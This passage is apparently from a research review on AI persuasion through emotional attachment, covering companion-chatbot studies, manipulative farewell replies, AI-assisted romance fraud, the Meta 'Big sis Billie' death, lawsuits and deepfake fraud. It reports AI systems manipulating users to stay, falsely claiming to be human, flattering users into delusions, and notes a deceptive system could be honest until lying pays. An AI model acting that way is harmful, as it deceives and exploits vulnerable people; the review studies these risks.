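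| People feel little obligation to a machine | A caller they believe is human, or one they already know | Only if it persuades them that a person is there |
| People dislike campaigns that use AI | Hiding the AI, or using human staff | Probably not |
| A campaign doesn't control the chatbot people use | The cooperation of the company that runs it | No |

The owner of a chatbot that people open every day has already solved the first and last of these problems, the first for far more people than any team of canvassers could visit. The subjects people raise and their beliefs about the chatbot are likely to limit the owner's ability to persuade them more than its lack of bodily presence does.

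The third obstacle is closest to the original doubt about disembodied AI and the hardest to settle with existing data. The debt collectors' advantage combined a human voice, human skill, quicker reminders and borrowers' knowledge that a person was calling. To separate these, a lender could have a current voice model make the same calls to two groups of borrowers, telling only one group at the start that it was an AI, and have human callers contact a third group on the same timetable. Telling the second group that the caller was human would be deceptive, and in many places illegal. Fraudsters are willing to deceive people this way, and in romance fraud the victim may believe for months in a person they have never met.

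## Emotional attachment to companion chatbots

People can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine. Some users describe love, friendship and grief for a chatbot they mostly typed to, although people usually bond with someone they can see and touch. It is less clear whether these feelings let the chatbot change what its users believe or do.

### How common is attachment?

Most surveys measure use, which is easier to count than attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults, a sample matched to the UK census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. 8% did so weekly and 4% daily, the latter equivalent to roughly 2.2 million of the UK's approximately 55 million adults. Among those who had used AI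 for these purposes, 68% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% used apps designed for companionship. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) cites an American survey of 2,969 adults in which about a quarter of the young adults had used chatbots to simulate romance.

Companionship looks rarer in chat records than in the survey. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Both results can be right, because someone who sought comfort from a chatbot once is counted in the survey but adds very few messages to the records.

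Neither kind of figure shows how many people would be distressed to lose their chatbot. Some questionnaires ask about this directly. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) asked young adults whether they felt "an unbearable emptiness" when a chatbot distanced itself from them. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) also covers guilt about neglecting the AI and a wish to comfort it, so it measures feeling responsible for a chatbot as well as relying on one.

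Average emotional dependence on chatbots is low in broad samples. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), participants averaged 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence after a week of daily chats. Strong attachment therefore seems uncommon among ordinary users, but even a small percentage of a billion users is a lot of people.

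### What makes a bond form through text

A chatbot answers at any hour, however often a user brings up the same problem. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that users of OpenAI's GPT-4o described it as a steady presence that didn't judge them. Constant availability probably contributes a good deal to attachment, but its effect is hard to test because nearly every chatbot has it.

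Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973, holds that people grow close by telling each other more about themselves, including more private things. Something similar seems to happen with chatbots. Hamada and Gu describe interviews with 18 people who had made friends with Replika, a companion app. The friendships began out of curiosity and deepened as the users came to trust the app and confide in it. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined companion chats and found that users tended to express dependence after describing their troubles and receiving support from the chatbot.

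Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics with an AI for four weeks. On 0–100 scales, those who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more (by 8.6 points) and felt more comfortable confiding in it (by 6.7 points). The gap in reliance grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth.

Memory seems to matter less than one might expect. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants whose model could see their earlier chats rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the model without access, and saw it as slightly more of a friend, but most other measures hardly changed. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a model about their relationships on five consecutive days. They felt closer to the model each day, whether or not it remembered the day before. A warm manner may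 partly make up for a lack of memory, since Kirk and colleagues found that people credited friendlier models with knowing them better even when the models had no record of them. Memory can also be unwelcome, and *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) discusses users whose companions raised subjects the users would rather not have discussed.

Agreement makes people feel understood. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial in which some participants used a chatbot that flattered them and took their side, while others used a neutral one. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and participants were less satisfied with their contact with real people. When participants could choose between flattering, neutral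 and challenging versions, 54.6% picked the flattering one.

All of these influences can work through words alone. That doesn't rule out a voice or a face making the bond stronger.

### Four weeks of text or voice

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, tested whether a chatbot affects people differently when it has a voice. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The main outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive or interferes with the rest of life.

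The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who spoke with the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although the advantage faded with heavy use. That analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot. But people assigned to voice used it for longer (5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, against 4.4 in text), so the assignment affected how much time they spent. Adjusting for time partly undoes the random assignment, because the people who typed for six minutes a day may have been unusually keen or unusually lonely.

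The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of either the channel or the topic on any of the four outcomes. The fading advantage of voice is therefore no longer a finding to rely on. With about 327 people per channel, a comparison of two channels had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2/327) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations,

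or about 0.16 points on the five-point dependence scale. (Adjusting for people's starting scores would improve on this.) The trial is decent evidence that a voice doesn't make people much more dependent than text does, but it can't rule out a small effect.

How much people chose to use the chatbot predicted these outcomes better than their assigned channel did. On every channel, those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent on it and saw less of other people. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* adds that total time predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor. But because people chose how much to use the chatbot, the cause is unclear. Lonely people may seek out the chatbot, the chatbot may keep them from seeing friends, or both.

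To get around part of this problem, Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for one day. The two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, and met more people in person. So AI use can cause some loneliness, even among people who mostly use it for work. However, if heavy use caused heavy users' loneliness, one would expect people who had used AI for more minutes a day to benefit more from giving it up, and they didn't.

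Giving up AI for two weeks had no significant effect on participants' emotional state. If most regular users were attached to ChatGPT, losing it should have upset them. But the participants had all agreed to give it up for $40 a week, and someone in love with a chatbot would probably have declined.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but smokers can crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy. Kirk, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and her colleagues asked whether the same could happen with a friendly AI.

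The researchers made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship by using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. At one extreme the model joked, showed concern and claimed feelings and experiences of its own, while at the other it was cold and formal. The 2,028 participants each talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

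| Measure (0–100) | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for the relationship-seeking ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for the relationship-seeking ones |
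| Interest in AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

People enjoyed the friendly versions less over time but became sadder when the conversations ended. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and extreme friendliness put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little less friendly than this, and that models had been getting friendlier each year.

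The pattern is real but mild. People's engagement ratings for the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. That timing fits attachment, but people also feel a little sad when a pleasant course ends.

Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. After a month, 44% did so. Their odds were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once, which implies that about 28% of the latter said goodbye. Many people therefore say goodbye out of politeness after one meeting, and the month seems to have added about 16 percentage points. The coldest version also got many goodbyes, so friendly and cold versions didn't differ on average.

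Averages can hide a vulnerable minority. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues associate with dependence. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal rather than political. Companion apps combine relationship-seeking models with personal conversations, and their users often talk for much longer than ten minutes.

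A smaller trial found less cause for alarm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. A habit is different from an emotional bond, but the result is evidence against the idea that most people find companions irresistible.

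### When a companion changes or disappears

Researchers can't ethically break up years-long relationships with chatbots for a trial, but companies sometimes break them up by changing their products. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users reacted as if a partner had died or turned cold. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers before withdrawing it in February 2026.

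Hamada and Gu describe a study that treated two chatbot updates as natural experiments, using 54,861 posts and surveys of 1,452 people. After the updates, people reacted more negatively, described the change as a loss more often and made more demands for the old version. One user had named the chatbot Rui and felt that without GPT-4o it was no longer Rui. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports that a Japanese user wrote about crying all morning.

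These reactions are good evidence that people can form strong bonds with a chatbot that has no body. GPT-4o had no face, and although Replika has an animated avatar, the update did not remove it. Replika users grieved because their companion no longer answered them in the same way.

The reactions don't show how common such bonds are, because people who don't mind an update rarely post about it. Before the final withdrawal, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, though free users no longer had the option. Some complaints were about ordinary faults, such as weaker reasoning.

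Users may also be wrong about what they have lost. Many called the newer models cold and robotic, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of the models, concluded that the difference was not in their empathy. Perhaps users missed a familiar writing style, or a chatbot that agreed with them more.

Grief for a chatbot doesn't show that it influenced its users' opinions or decisions. People also become attached to AIBO robot dogs, which can't argue for anything. Hamada and Gu mention that Buddhist temples in Japan have held memorial services since 2015 for AIBOs that nobody could repair. One head priest performed the rites for nearly 900 of them.

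In the #keep4o campaign, users did act on their attachment to a chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher who considers such attachment a safety concern, because people who love a model may oppose its withdrawal. The worry is reasonable, since a company might need to withdraw a dangerous model quickly. But the campaign does not show that the chatbot persuaded its users, who were defending something they already wanted to keep, as Coca-Cola's customers were when they forced the company to bring back its old recipe in 1985. A harder test is whether a chatbot can use a bond to get people to do something they did not already want to do.

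### Appeals to stay

Some companion apps already try to persuade users on a small scale, by pressing them to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user and collected 200 replies to its farewells from each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies were manipulative. Some tried to make the user feel guilty about leaving, and others hinted at a secret or ignored the goodbye. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies. The farewells came after only four exchanges, so the apps used these tactics before a bond had time to form.

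De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted by text with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
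| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that all five manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times in messages sent, but the baseline was about a quarter of a message, and even the most effective reply kept people for only an extra 82 seconds. A person who says "one more thing" and stops is also likely to get a reply. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had stayed, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

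Curiosity explained why the hint worked, while anger led people to write back to the other replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Many were simply polite. When the companion tried to restrain one person, they offered to come back after eight that evening.

Of the replies, the plea relies most on attachment, and it kept people chatting for the shortest time. It uses the same kind of leverage as the mother's sadness in the flowers example from *levels of superpersuasion*. But the participants had met this companion only 15 minutes earlier, whereas a child has known their mother all their life. A plea might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

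In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. De Freitas and colleagues infer that manipulation doesn't need a deep bond. That is reasonable for manipulation that relies on curiosity, since a stranger can arouse curiosity as easily as a friend can. But a ten-minute difference is too short to show what a long relationship would add.

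A chatbot's attempts to stop a user from leaving can also backfire. When another group read these exchanges, the plea and the pretended grab made them more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint did not have this effect, so a company that wants to keep its users has more reason to have its chatbot arouse their curiosity than declare that it needs them.

### Does attachment turn into influence?

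Chatbots can influence people's personal decisions without a long relationship. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5% of a comparison group who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that people readily say yes to this question. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. Nobody checked whether participants had done so, and some probably planned to do those things anyway.

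An emotional bond could add to a chatbot's persuasive power. The best randomised evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who found that relationship-seeking versions of an AI raised reliance on it by 2.7 points out of 100, less than half their effect on sadness at the end of conversations. A friendlier manner may therefore increase influence a little, but much of its effect is on feelings. The effect on following advice could be even smaller, because the reliance measure included wanting to discuss problems with the AI as well as acting on its advice and using its information.

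In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants felt closer to the model with each session and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than a friend or an expert. But they also rated the model as more competent and more useful each day, which may explain both trends. Akbulut and colleagues say their study can't show whether closeness changes behaviour.

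Other experiments give reason to doubt that affection persuades people. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an assistant argued against expert recommendations in a fictional scenario, so none of the 407 participants had prior opinions. People who trusted the assistant more were more easily persuaded, but warmth did not increase persuasion through trust. The most persuasive version had a neutral tone and did not use the participant's context. Similarly, people liked human canvassers more when they listened well, but were not more persuaded by them.

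A good track record seems to make an assistant more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which an assistant was either helpful or unhelpful over several questions and then argued for a false answer. If participants had learned which of their earlier answers were right, the helpful assistant persuaded 67% of them, significantly more than the unhelpful one did. Without that feedback, past helpfulness made no difference. People come to rely on a good mechanic in the same way, without needing to be fond of him. A deceptive system could exploit this trust by being honest until it had something to gain from lying.

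No published experiment seems to have compared a companion that people have known for months with an unfamiliar chatbot making the same case. Kalla's field experiment comes fairly close, because people in one group had been using an ordinary chatbot before their openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved opinion about as much as the one-off chats about college tuition in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The topics and participants differed, so the match may be a coincidence, and a chatbot used for recipes is not a companion. But these results don't suggest that familiarity makes a chatbot much more persuasive. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, the models lost some of their advantage as people got to know them.

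Kirk and colleagues found one change in belief that depended on repeated contact. After a month with relationship-seeking chatbots, people were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, while a single conversation had no such effect. These chatbots claimed to have feelings, and people may have believed them without becoming attached to them. Even so, someone who thinks their companion can suffer has a new reason to do what it asks.

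### The people who choose companions

The strongest bonds appear among people who sought out a companion, and these people are often lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study of students who used Replika, 90% of whom were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. Their grief may therefore reflect their circumstances as much as the technology, and someone with a busy social life might feel nothing after a year with the same app.

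This objection is a good reason not to generalise from companion users to everyone. The randomised trials avoid it and can measure cause and effect, but they recruited ordinary adults for a few minutes a day and so produced only weak attachments. The evidence on strong attachments is therefore mostly observational.

Even if only a small minority of people bond with companion chatbots, that is limited evidence that chatbots need a body to gain influence. A persuader who wants votes needs to reach many people, but one who wants money or secrets may need only a few, and would look for lonely people anyway. For that purpose, the relevant evidence is how a companion affects the people who have bonded with it.

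To test how attachment affects persuasion, researchers could recruit people who have used one companion chatbot for at least six months and ask them to give part of a real payment to charity. The request would come, by random assignment, from their companion, a new chatbot running on the same model, or a human stranger by text. Companion users bring their habits to a new chatbot, which complicates the comparison. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had a companion spent a month with a generic chatbot, and from the third week they responded to it much as they did to their own. The new chatbot would therefore have to make its request early, before participants became familiar with it.

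## Covert relationships and reported cases of harm

Romance fraudsters contact strangers online, write to them for weeks or months as a friend or lover, and then exploit the emotional bond to steer them towards a fake investment. Because they do most of this in text, their results show how much people will sacrifice for someone they know mainly through messages. An AI system that could do the same work would be able to influence people through their attachment to it.

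### Romance fraud by text

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports that victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to human fraudsters they have never met. This counts against Dreyfus's view that serious trust depends on having been in the same room. He could reply that the fraudsters select for unusual trust. They drop anyone who replies rarely, keeps doubting or has little money, so their victims are a small and untypical group. Text alone is not always enough either, since insiders described brief faked video calls as routine.

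Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to work as scammers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Senior staff also took over when it was time to take the money, since a mistake then could waste weeks of work. So people with a financial stake in how well AI persuades did not yet trust it to ask victims for the money, although they may have underestimated it.

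The researchers also ran an experiment with 32 people, recruited mostly through a university, of whom 22 finished. Each participant exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed that both were human. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless mobile app. About ten people (46%) did so for the AI, and about four (18%) did so for the human.

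A gap of six people is more likely to arise by chance if fewer people installed both apps. An exact test gives p ≈ 0.03 if all four people who installed the app the human asked them to install also installed the AI's, and p ≈ 0.18 if none of them did.

Participants also trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable they found their partners could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Several described the AI as kind or a good listener, but that may not be why they installed the app, since good listening did not make human canvassers more persuasive. The AI also recommended a productivity tool while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have had more use for the tool. The human partners were doing the job as part of their normal university duties, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers,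 who have months of practice and work under threat, would probably do better.

Installing a free app takes a minute, and deleting it undoes the harm. The participants also knew they were in a university study, so they had good reason to think nobody would rob them. Someone whose new friend asks for their savings has far more reason to consult a relative or insist on meeting. The request to install an app does resemble a step in the real fraud, where victims install a fake investment app, but those victims still have to pay afterwards. Gressel and colleagues say their figures reflect trust rather than predicted financial loss.

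When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight, but some participants had felt brief doubts during the week and carried on trusting the AI. In a separate test, the researchers instructed three commercial models to pass as human, then asked them 300 times in total whether they were AI. None of the replies disclosed that they were. People may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, as the Chinese debt-collection study suggested, but that doesn't limit an AI's influence when they believe it is human.

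### The man who set out to meet a chatbot

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, packed a suitcase to visit "Big sis Billie", a chatbot that Meta had created for Facebook Messenger and that he believed was a young woman in New York. Horwitz (2025) reports in the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* that Wongbandue fell while hurrying to catch a train in the dark. He died from his injuries three days later.

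The chatbot's part in his journey is unusually well documented because his family gave Reuters the transcript, which is only about a thousand words long. The chatbot professed romantic feelings and proposed a meeting. When Wongbandue asked repeatedly whether it was real, it wrote that it was, then gave him an address and a door code. A notice at the top of the chat said that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under the chatbot's name, beside a blue check mark like the ones Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

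Meta declined to comment on the death but confirmed that an internal policy document was genuine. According to Horwitz, the document did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real people. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found the same chatbot still suggesting dates, so Wongbandue's conversation was not a one-off malfunction.

Wongbandue's wife tried to talk him out of the trip at home, and his daughter tried by telephone. The family called the police, who could only persuade him to carry a tracking device. A short exchange of text therefore influenced this decision more than people in the room with him did, including one who had known him for some forty years. But Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening, so his case is weak evidence of how a healthy adult would respond to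 the same messages. It also gives some support to the view that lacking a body limits AI's persuasive power, because the prospect of meeting someone in person drew him out of the house.

### What the lawsuits allege

Other cases come from court filings, which give one side's claims. In March 2026 the family of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google over his suicide the previous October. According to Fortune (2026), the suit alleges that he talked to Google's Gemini chatbot as if it were his wife and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami airport. He allegedly went there armed with knives to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck, which never came. Google has expressed sympathy to the family. According to The Decoder, the *Wall Street Journal* saw transcripts of the chats, and Gavalas had no documented history of mental health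 problems. The transcripts give some support to the account of what Gemini wrote, but they can't show whether those messages caused his death.

Unlike Wongbandue, Gavalas spoke to the chatbot aloud. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, his family says its tone changed once he started using the voice service. If so, the voice may have made the relationship more intense. But The Decoder reports that he also upgraded to a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that the escalation followed both changes. This case alone can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the new model.

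State governments have brought broader cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections and will keep improving them. All the alleged incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it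 gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Even if the states win, the result might not show how persuasive ChatGPT is. They are suing under consumer protection laws, and a state can generally win such a case by showing that a company misled the public about its product, without proving that the product changed anyone's mind. The private lawsuits address persuasion more directly, because the plaintiffs have to show that ChatGPT caused the harm unless OpenAI settles first. Fortune (2025) reported seven of these suits, filed on behalf of six adults and a teenager, which claim that ChatGPT drove people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems.

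### When a face is proof of identity

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email about a confidential transaction, apparently from the firm's chief financial officer. He was suspicious, but then he joined a video meeting with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that he put his suspicions aside and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers.

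This case is weaker evidence that faces persuade than it first appears. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police's view that the meeting was a recording, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fraudster soon ended the meeting and sent further instructions by instant message. The faces convinced the employee that the order came from his boss, but he obeyed because of his boss's authority, and would probably have obeyed a letter if he had been sure who wrote it.

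A face serves as proof of identity rather than persuasion if a secret password would have worked just as well and a pleasant stranger's face would not have worked at all. Both conditions seem to hold for the Arup fraud. They hold even more clearly for another Hong Kong case in the government's reply, in which a gang allegedly used face-swapping software to apply for online loans in other people's names. Those faces only had to match a stolen identity. By contrast, a voter has never seen the canvasser at the door before, so any help the canvasser's face gives is persuasion.

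A face is good proof of identity only while it is hard to fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the employee thought there was a 20% chance that the email was genuine. A real finance chief would look right on a video call 99% of the time. If only one fraudster in a thousand could manage it, the employee should become

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 99.6%

confident after the call. If half of fraudsters could manage it, his confidence should rise only to

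(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%.

In early 2024, few people had reason to use the second calculation. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, later tried to fake a live video of himself with free software. He said in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025) that it took him about 45 minutes, though the result was not very convincing.

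Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a suspicious video caller to turn their head, and to confirm any request for money by telephone. The first check exposes only flawed deepfakes, and deepfakes are improving. Calling a number the employee already had would have exposed the Arup fraud, however realistic the faces were.

An AI system without a body is at a disadvantage when it claims to be a particular person and the listener demands proof. Fake video can remove much of that disadvantage, but not when the listener insists on meeting in person. An AI that argues about tax policy under its own name does not face this problem. Some listeners accept very weak proof, as Wongbandue did when he asked whether Billie was real and believed a typed answer.

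### What a case can establish

The well-documented case of Wongbandue's death shows that a text chatbot can get a person to leave home to meet it.

Cases reveal much less about how often this happens. Journalists hear about the man who went to the station, but not about the people who dismissed the chatbot's invitation. Victims may also stay silent. Hong Kong's police received only three reports of fraud with faked faces or voices between the start of 2023 and May 2024, whereas Greig believes such fraud is more common than many people realise. Both could be right if companies prefer to hide their losses.

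It is also hard to know what would have happened without the chatbot. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If they were like everyone else, about

800,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 72,000

of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some would have confided in it beforehand. A chatbot may also talk some people out of suicide, and those conversations don't lead to lawsuits.

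A transcript can make it clearer why someone took a particular action. Wongbandue might have wandered off and fallen on another evening, but he wouldn't have set out for an invented woman's apartment if the chatbot hadn't invited him. So it is much easier to attribute his journey to the chatbot than to say whether he would have lived longer without it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. In a "delusional spiral", a user's false beliefs and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other over many messages. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported such spirals to build 677 test conversations. It finds that current chatbots still respond in ways associated with these spirals, which makes the cases harder to dismiss as a fault of old models. But both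 studies draw on people who reported harm, so they can't show how common it is, and *DelusionEval* measures what chatbots write rather than what users come to believe.

### How often chatbots distort beliefs or choices

The best estimate of how often harm occurs comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to rate the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages. They distinguished conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or choices from those with signs that this had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted.

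| What the conversation showed | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 a day with signs of distorted belief and 18,000 with signs of distorted action. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

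Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. Errors by the rating model could instead make the figures too high. Its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale more than 95% of the time, which is good for common events but less reassuring for very rare ones. If it wrongly flagged 2 in every 10,000 ordinary conversations, those mistakes would account for about 40% of the apparent cases of distorted belief. The figures also count conversations rather than people, so one troubled user can be counted dozens of times.

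The most common problem was that Claude flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed, for instance that colleagues or intelligence services were plotting against them. Users usually sought this agreement and built on it. Most of these cases therefore did not involve persuading someone of a new view. Claude may still have changed users' beliefs by making them more certain, but a sympathetic friend might have done the same. Sharma and colleagues did not compare these conversations with human ones, so they can't say whether Claude did this more often than people do.

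There is less evidence on how common deliberate manipulation is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes attempts to use AI to change people's political views or take their money, but finds limited systematic evidence that such manipulation is widespread or more effective than human-made content. It adds that being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a laboratory, and that competing views may limit the influence of any one source. But covert persuasion can go unnoticed, as it did in the Reddit experiment.

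Strong attachment is uncommon, but among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion more often when the user was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Attachment could make people easier to influence. It could also result from the distortion, because someone whose family rejects their conspiracy theory may grow attached to the chatbot that takes it seriously.
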